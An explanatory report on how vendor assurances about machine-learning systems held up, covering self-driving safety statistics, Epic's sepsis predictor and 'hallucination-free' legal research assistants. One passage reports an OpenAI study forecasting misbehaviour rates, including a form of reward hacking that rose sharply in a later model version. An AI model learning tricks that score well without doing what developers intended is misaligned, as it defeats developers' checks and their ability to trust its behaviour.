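# Vendor assurances about machine-learning systems and how they held up

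## What counts as an assurance, and what evidence can support one

Companies that sell or run machine-learning systems often assure buyers, regulators and the public that the systems are accurate or safe. People rely on these assurances because few outsiders can inspect the software. Some of these assurances have held up well and others badly. For example, the legal publisher LexisNexis launched a research assistant with the promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that product and two from its rival Thomson Reuters, and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

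A learning system is software whose developers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing it out rule by rule. An assurance is a public or contractual statement by a developer or vendor that such a system is accurate, safe or repaired. An assurance is warranted if the evidence the vendor held at the time supported it in full. A documented failure is one established by a measurement, an official investigation, a court finding or the company's own admission.

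Whether an assurance was warranted and whether the system later failed are separate questions. Suppose a vendor tests a product on 10,000 cases from three hospitals, finds a 2% error rate and tells buyers exactly that. If the error rate at a fourth hospital is then 10%, the product has failed there, but the assurance was still warranted. A vendor who promises a 2% error rate without testing the product gives an unwarranted assurance, even if the figure turns out to be right.

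### The habit of assuming that the product works

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that both critics and promoters of AI tend to argue about whether a system is fair, explainable or open to misuse without first asking whether it does its job. They called this habit the "functionality assumption".

In 2015 ETS, which ran English tests for foreign students, used voice recognition to look for candidates who had sent someone else to sit the exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The British Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results, but it began cancelling visas without first asking an outside expert about them. Experts on the two sides of the later dispute put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. If those figures describe the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, ETS wrongly accused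 between about 340 and 10,000 people.

For wider evidence, Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases from a public list of more than 800 AI controversies, keeping those from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted the failures into four groups: tasks that no system could do, engineering failures, failures that appeared after deployment, and failures of communication, which include overstated claims. A collection of only failures cannot show that deployed AI systems "often do not work", as the paper's opening sentence claims, and AI systems have improved a great deal since 2022. The cases still support the narrower conclusion that someone has to establish whether each product works for each task.

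In the same paper, Raji and colleagues consider whether "working" could mean living up to the vendor's claims. They call that definition incomplete because a vendor can choose a specification that does not solve the buyer's problem. A warranted assurance may therefore describe a product that is useless to the buyer, who has to ask whether the specification fits the problem as well as whether the vendor is honest.

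### The five parts of a checkable claim

An outsider can check a claim only if it includes five parts: what the vendor measured, the comparator (what the system is compared with, such as human drivers on the same streets), the exposure (the amount of use over which failures were counted), the operating conditions (the places, users, tasks and settings the claim covers) and the software version. For comparisons involving deployed systems, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, list the same parts, except that they omit the version and add the process that produced the data. Crash records can include the version. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) sorts 648 crashes of the driverless-taxi company Waymo by three versions of its software.

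The slogan "safer than humans" has none of the five. It doesn't specify a measure of safety, and a car could have fewer minor crashes than human drivers but more deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives American rates per 100 million miles of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, and the estimate that allows for them raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382. A fleet that logs every scrape will therefore look bad if it is compared with the reported rate, though it may look good compared with the higher estimate.

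"Humans" is no more exact. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, gives 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island and 1.59 in New Mexico, so the same car could be safer than drivers in New Mexico and more dangerous than drivers in Rhode Island. An invented example of a fully specified claim is that version 5 had 0.8 injury crashes per million miles over 20 million driverless miles on the surface streets of Phoenix, against 1.1 for human drivers on those streets. An outsider with the data could check whether that claim is true.

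Large companies have also left parts of their assurances unstated, and Raji and colleagues describe two cases. Microsoft announced in 2018 that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do. Outside researchers found that it no longer matched human translators when judges saw whole documents or when it was compared with an expert. Amazon sold a face-recognition service, Rekognition, to police forces. The American Civil Liberties Union ran it at the default setting and got false matches between police mugshots and 28 members of Congress. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, an operating condition its sales pitch had never stated. Its own promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to go higher was in manuals that users did not read.

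Filling in the parts usually takes data that only the vendor has. Lin and colleagues point out that public crash reports list events without the miles driven, so a large fleet looks worse than a small one regardless of how well it drives. The operator knows the mileage, but it also has an interest in the result, and it may choose the comparator and decide which events count. Lin and colleagues would still let operators take part, since a proper comparison is often impossible without them, but they ask for open definitions and methods, and for independent replication where possible. That seems right, though it leaves outsiders dependent on the operator's willingness to share data.

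### Why learning systems make assurances hard to support

In conventional software, a reviewer can read the rule that triggers a brake or rejects a payment. The developers of a learning system choose the data and the training procedure, but the system's behaviour results from fitting it to the data, and no line of code states what it will do with a new input. The evidence therefore consists mostly of tests on samples, which support conclusions only about similar inputs. Raji and colleagues cite image-recognition models that developers had tested on artificial distortions but that then faltered on real changes of lighting or pose. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concludes more generally that some faults appear only in real use, so even an informative test may not support a firm statement about the product.

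Conditions also shift after the test, and vendors replace the software. Some of the best evidence on both comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues there tried to forecast how often new versions of the model behind ChatGPT would misbehave. They took the opening turns of real past conversations, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. After release, they ran the same count on live traffic. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between versions, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time.

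The predicted sizes were less reliable. One form of reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted, was new in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4 the team predicted 1.7 cases of it per 100,000 replies and then measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Averaged over 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, in part because many rates hardly changed. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more during the life of one version than between versions, although changes to OpenAI's standing instructions to the model complicate that comparison. These researchers had the developer's own traffic to work with, and a vendor with a few hundred test questions knows much less about how its model will behave next month.

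Tests can also miss rare faults. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. A fault that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but it will occur about 1,000 times a day in a service that answers a billion queries daily.

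### What a record without failures can prove

The rule of three estimates how high a failure rate could plausibly be when no failures have been observed. After n trials with no failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without serious complications.

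If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p compatible with a clean record, allowing a 5% risk of error, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch applied this formula to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

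Drug companies use the rule for side effects that no trial participant suffered. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance recommends the rule over frequencies calculated from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in.

Human drivers have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012 miles, or 250 million, without a death before the upper bound on its death rate falls to theirs. Drivers of ordinary human skill would cause about three deaths over that distance, and would cause none about one time in twenty. The required distance grows as roads get safer. It is 252 million miles at the 2024 rate that NHTSA reports, 1.19, and 273 million at the early estimate for 2025, 1.10. Kalra and Paddock used 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years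 of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

All this assumes a perfect record. A single death raises the distance needed at the rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles to about 395 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%. More common events require far fewer miles. About 4 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, are enough to bring the upper bound down to the human rate for that event. A company with a few million miles can therefore have good evidence about crashes but almost none about deaths.

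Kalra and Paddock concluded in 2016 that no developer could drive the necessary miles before putting the cars on sale. Mileage on that scale has since become attainable, but through commercial service. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo's published driverless mileage was 170.7 million at the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026.

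Even so, the rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the failure rate stays constant and someone notices every failure. Learning systems make all three hard to meet. Copies of one model share its flaws, so a thousand near-identical queries provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. An update may change the failure rate, so strictly the count starts again after each one. The 648 Waymo crashes mentioned above happened over an estimated 116 million miles. If the three software versions had shared that distance equally, each would have driven about 39 million miles, well short of the distance needed to support a claim about deaths.

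### Accuracy figures for systems that raise alerts

Many machine-learning systems sort cases into groups, such as patients who need attention and patients who do not. Vendors often quote a single accuracy figure for these systems. The invented counts below, for a hospital system that warns of an illness, show why one figure is not enough.

| | Fell ill | Stayed well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 190 | 230 |
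| No alert | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 230, or about 17%. A salesman can quote the 80% even though most of the alerts that nurses have to handle are false. Accuracy is the share of all patients the system sorted correctly, which is also 80% (40 plus 760 out of 1,000). A system that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 95%, because only 50 of the 1,000 patients are true cases.

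Positive predictive value also depends on how common the illness is where the software is used. If 10 patients in 1,000 fall ill instead of 50, and nothing else changes, the same software will catch 8 of the 10 and raise 198 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alerts will be correct.

Most such systems give each patient a score and raise an alert above some threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate ill patients from healthy ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC doesn't account for how common the illness is,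 so a system with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms if the illness is rare.

### Kinds of record, and the choice of cases

The evidence that an assurance failed also varies in strength. Only a measurement, such as a count of errors over a known number of cases, yields a rate, and that rate is only as good as the sample. An official finding comes from a body that can often compel a company to hand over documents, but it usually concerns one event or product. Opening an investigation establishes nothing by itself. An admission is credible because it runs against the company's interest, but the company chooses the wording. A verdict settles who is liable on the evidence before the court, and an appeal may overturn it. When a company settles without admitting fault, the public learns little beyond the fact that it paid. An allegation is one party's untested account. Neither such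 a settlement nor an allegation therefore counts as a documented failure, however large the sum or serious the charge.

All these records depend on somebody having made the failure visible. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, acknowledges that it covers only what organisations disclose and what courts, regulators and journalists bring to light. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it; the database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definitions. If half the incidents reaching each filter got through, fewer than 2 in 100 would enter the database. Those that do tend to be sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English-speaking people, and *Whose Risks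 Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world.

The nine cases that follow are more strongly biased in the same way. They were chosen because their records are unusually full, with a dated statement and a measurement, finding or admission to compare it with. They can show how assurances go wrong or hold up, but not how often, so they can't support a failure rate for the industry or a ranking of companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gives the same warning about its own counts, because safeguards that hold are seldom reported and a vendor that discloses its failures thoroughly is more visible in the record than one that keeps quiet. The same reasoning applies to several of the companies here.

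## Epic's sepsis predictor: a score that fell when hospitals tested it

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's out-of-control response to an infection. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors have no definitive test. Many hospitals therefore run software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when someone may be developing sepsis.

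Epic Systems makes medical-record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used when researchers tested the company's sepsis predictor, the Epic Sepsis Model. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed and checked the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

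The first version was a penalized logistic regression. It multiplied each item in the record by a weight, added the results into a sum z, and turned z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A sum of −2.75, for example, becomes a probability of 0.06, or a score of 6 on Epic's scale of 0 to 100. "Penalized" means that the fitting procedure keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support large ones, so that the model picks up less noise. The inputs included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. Epic advised hospitals to set the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

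Epic's information sheet for hospitals gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, well above the 0.5 of guesswork.

### The Michigan test

In June 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan, among them Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published an external validation of the model, meaning a test on data from a site not involved in building it. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalizations. The model's AUC was 0.63.

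The university's hospitals used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were correct, a positive predictive value of about 12%. Staff would therefore have to assess roughly eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Singh gave the same figure in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation reports a higher figure from the paper, 15 patients per case, which doesn't match these counts. If staff instead reassessed a patient at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next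 four hours, they would need 109 assessments per case.

An alert is most useful when doctors have not yet acted, so the team also checked which patients had received antibiotics by three hours after the onset of sepsis. Of the 843 cases the model flagged, 183 had not. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) describes these as 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed, but 183 is 7% of all 2,552 cases. About 60% of the 1,709 unflagged cases received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 that the model missed and doctors treated late. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the cases with late treatment, rather than 7%, and generated 38 alerts for each one it flagged.

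### What counts as sepsis, and from when

Epic's developers and the Michigan team used different definitions of sepsis. Epic counted the stays that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Singh objected that billing habits vary between hospitals and departments, so the codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. The Michigan team required clinical evidence. A case had to meet the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or have a sepsis code along with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

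The definition of sepsis determines how many true cases there are, which strongly affects what share of alerts are correct. In an earlier test, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) used billing codes to define sepsis, as Epic had. They studied 8,206 hospitalizations at five Colorado hospitals and counted sepsis in 18% of them, compared with 7% at Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.73 and a positive predictive value of 44%. If only 7% of the Colorado stays had involved sepsis, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the positive predictive value would have been about 20%. The hospitals and their patients also differed, so the definition may not explain all of the difference in sepsis rates.

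Epic also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. As Singh put it, the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Because the inputs included medicines, its predictions could also reflect a doctor's suspicion already evident in the record.

Suppose a patient scores 3 all morning. At noon a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, which raises the score to 9, and at three o'clock the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who takes the highest score before three o'clock will credit the model with a correct warning, while one who only counts scores from before noon will record a miss. Researchers call this problem label leakage, because the model's inputs already contain part of the answer.

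The Colorado data had shown in 2019 that the score crossed the alert threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate measurement, a blood test that often marks the start of a sepsis work-up. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, noted that the hospitals' existing detection programme might already have picked up some of these patients. They added that the model did not run in the emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

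Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the effect of timing directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They calculated the model's performance three times on the same 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Each calculation used the highest score up to a different cut-off time.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
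|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A sign of treatment meant an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. Once Kamran and colleagues removed the scores that followed these orders, the model did no better than chance. The blood culture order made the most difference. The AUC was 0.53 when they used only scores from before that order, compared with 0.61 when they used only scores from before the order for fluids.

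Leakage explains at most part of the fall, because early prediction is harder for any model. At the first sign of treatment, the typical record held 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, excluding doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, more than half the drop in Epic's model, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the comparison model had different inputs and training, this is only a rough guide to how much leakage contributed. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, said only that the team suspected some inputs of encoding clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally", in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

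Timing also affected the results outside Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the first version on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The software raised an alert at some point in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis, or 41%, but its sensitivity within a six-hour window for sepsis was 14.7%.

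### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported a statement in which the company called the Michigan set-up hypothetical. Epic said that the threshold was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that attending doctors and nurses would want a higher one. It said that each health system had to tune the model before using it. Epic also said that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and that in real use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who received antibiotics late.

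The objection about the threshold has some merit for the number of alerts, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer. But the model would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold can't explain the drop in AUC from 0.76 to 0.63, because the AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic also told *Wired* that the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and it cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found only one published study suggesting that the model had improved outcomes. That study compared patients before and after the alerts began and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44%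 lower afterward. Dutta and colleagues consider it prone to bias because it identified cases by billing codes and because staff who are looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no patient does better. Using a billing-code definition, Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.83 for the model, at the top of the range Epic had given hospitals.

Singh and Epic disagreed over the definition and timing of sepsis, not over whether Epic had done its analysis correctly, according to the University of Michigan's account of the study. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning to hospitals or patients. On Twitter, Singh asked people not to mock the company, but argued that a firm that controls the record system and also sells models inside it should face closer scrutiny.

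### What Epic's data could support

Epic could have told hospitals, based on its own data, that the score ranked stays billed as sepsis above other stays in 76% to 83% of pairs at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Later tests did not show that this was false.

Epic could not tell from the data how the model would perform elsewhere. The Colorado result of 0.73 was already a little below the range, though it used billing codes as Epic had. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises later work on nine hospitals, which found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, a pattern that three health systems are too few to show.

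The data also could not show that the model would warn doctors of anything they didn't know, and including more encounters would not have changed this. In its reply, Epic said the model was meant to find patients who are hard to recognise and might otherwise be missed. But if doctors never recognised a patient's sepsis, the hospital would not normally have billed for it, and Epic's evaluation would have counted an alert on that patient as a false alarm. In the cases it did count as sepsis, the evaluation defined onset as the moment when a clinician acted.

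The AUC therefore supported a claim about billed sepsis at three health systems, but not a claim of early warning. Epic also had less excuse for not investigating the timing from February 2019, when one of its employees co-wrote the paper that reported the seven-hour lag. Customers may well have been able to look up the definitions, as the company's remark about transparency implies, but this was harder for outsiders. Patient Safety Solutions quotes the Michigan team's complaint about "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

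### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before use and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. That definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, which researchers usually infer from orders for a culture and antibiotics. The new version also replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it.

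The 2021 figures apply only to the old version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the new version to its own records. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, the new version was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site.

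Two features of the test may make the new version look better than it is. Clinicians saw its alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that count as signs of infection under Sepsis-3, although Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to disregard scores from the first hour when no blood count was available, which excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. This test, too, could not count sepsis that doctors never treated, because the definition depends on their orders.

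The new version's measured performance still varies widely with the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran it without alerting staff on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the Boston area. They evaluated the same predictions against Sepsis-3, Medicare's SEP-1 quality standard, and the CDC's surveillance definition.

| Definition | Cases | AUC, all encounters | AUC, patients admitted through the emergency department |
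|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The last column is lower because 68% of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most of those patients were plainly not septic, and easy comparisons raise a model's AUC. Comparing 0.89 with the 0.63 of 2021 is therefore misleading, because the 2021 figure came from patients admitted to hospital. The fair measure of progress is the gap between the two versions on the same patients. Timing also had some effect in Boston. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC held steady with scores from before the orders for cultures and antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 with scores from before the first lactate order.

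Evaluators also choose whether to count patients or predictions. The software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and most evaluations use only the highest score from each stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used this method for 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system and got an AUC of 0.86. They then tested, for each hour of the same stays, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and the average AUC was 0.62. False alerts rose from 6 to 24 for every true one. Tufts had not trained the model on its own patients, which may have lowered both results. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions, using a different calculation and a 12-hour window, and got AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85.

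Epic's claims about the new version have held up much better than its claims about the old one. Dutta and colleagues cite a company document that gives an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 under Sepsis-3, and a positive predictive value of 14% to 20% when the threshold is set to catch 60% of cases. At the same sensitivity, the four health systems measured a positive predictive value of 13% to 26%. Epic used a standard definition of sepsis and disclosed that most alerts will be false, so a hospital can plan for the extra work. Nobody has yet shown that the new version reduces deaths.

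Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

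## Legal research assistants sold as free of hallucinations

Much of the argument over Epic's model was about what counts as sepsis. Sellers of legal research software had a similar argument with researchers over what counts as a hallucination. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both were about to launch AI research assistants and told lawyers that their products would avoid this problem.

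### How the tools search and write

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. If a lawyer asks it for the year of an obscure decision, it may give a plausible year that is wrong. Legal research tools add a search step, and developers call the combination retrieval-augmented generation. LLRX's *The Truth About Hallucinations in Legal Research AI* (2023) described the sequence shortly before the new products came out. The software searches a database of legal texts using the lawyer's question. Some products convert the question and each text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and select the texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The software then passes the question and the best passages to the language model, with an instruction to keep to those passages. The model writes an answer with citations, which the lawyer can click to open the sources.

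Magesh and colleagues tested the products and found that errors can enter at each step. The search can return the wrong passage. The researchers asked LexisNexis's assistant, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered a real but obscure decision by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the text used the word "judge" nine times. Similar wording is also a poor sign of relevance in law, because a rule may apply in only one state or a later court may have overturned it.

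The model can also misread a relevant passage. Westlaw's assistant cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, when the court had ruled the opposite.

A citation can be real and still not support the sentence it follows, so a lawyer who checks only that the link opens would miss the error. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that Missouri law makes unauthorized sleeping on state-owned land a misdemeanor, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck down that law in *Byrd*.

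Legal databases can themselves contain fake cases. The judge in the ChatGPT case attached the text of one invented decision to his ruling, and according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both Westlaw and Lexis at first added the full text to their databases.

### What the companies promised

In May 2023 Jeff Pfeifer, the chief product officer of LexisNexis, said that no generative AI platform was "hallucination-free", according to ABA Journal's *LexisNexis announces new generative artificial intelligence platform*. Five months later the company launched Lexis+ AI, promising hallucination-free linked citations, and in 2024 it strengthened the claim to "100% hallucination-free". The launch announcement also said, more cautiously, that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content".

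The slogan covers only citations that have links. Pfeifer later explained that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation against its own data. On that reading, LexisNexis promised that the linked documents exist, which is true almost by design, but not that they support the sentences citing them. Magesh and colleagues pointed out that a tool could meet this standard by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*. They also cited a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had referred to cases decided in 2025, which would break even the narrow promise.

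Buyers were unlikely to interpret the slogan so narrowly, and at least one specialist did not. The headline of LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) included the phrase "hallucination-free answers". The article's author, legal technology journalist Bob Ambrogi, praised the product for not hallucinating, although LexisNexis had not let reporters try it before the release.

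Other companies made broader claims. Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'", because it answered from reliable sources or not at all. In Thomson Reuters' *Legal research meets generative AI*, a product director for Westlaw defined hallucinations as responses that sound plausible but are completely false, and said, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw."

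In February 2024 Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said on a podcast that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". His next sentence was about made-up case names and statutes, so he apparently meant "hallucinations" in a narrower sense than his colleague did. None of the three companies published test results to support its claims.

### The Stanford and Yale test

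Magesh and colleagues, of Stanford and Yale, assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running the tests, so that they could not choose questions afterward to make the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion. The last 22 rested on a false premise, including one that asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

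The researchers graded every answer by hand. An answer was accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct statement without a source. It was hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer might correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. That answer is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, incomplete if it cites nothing, and hallucinated if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A grader who had not seen the original marks regraded 48 answers and gave the same mark to 85% of them.

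| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

The last column follows from the two before it. With 202 questions, the sampling error is about ±5 percentage points for the 17% rate and between ±6 and ±7 points for the 33% rate.

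Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for mistakes. If both tools had made errors at the same rate per word, the extra length would have raised a rate of 17% to about 26%, so length can explain roughly half of the gap. The tools also tended to fail differently. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI, while faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the search had found useful material.

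Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspected that the software added citations after writing the answer and withheld any that Westlaw's system had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard left the false statements in the answer and removed the reader's easiest way of catching them.

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, the general model tested for comparison. But the two Thomson Reuters tools' complete answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was low largely because of the questions it did not answer. The comparison also put GPT-4 at somewhat of a disadvantage, since it had no search function and was instructed not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

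### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of guides, templates and checklists. The company objected that this tool was not meant for research into cases and statutes, and said the right product was Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that the company had refused three requests for access to that product. Thomson Reuters then granted access. The Westlaw tool answered twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

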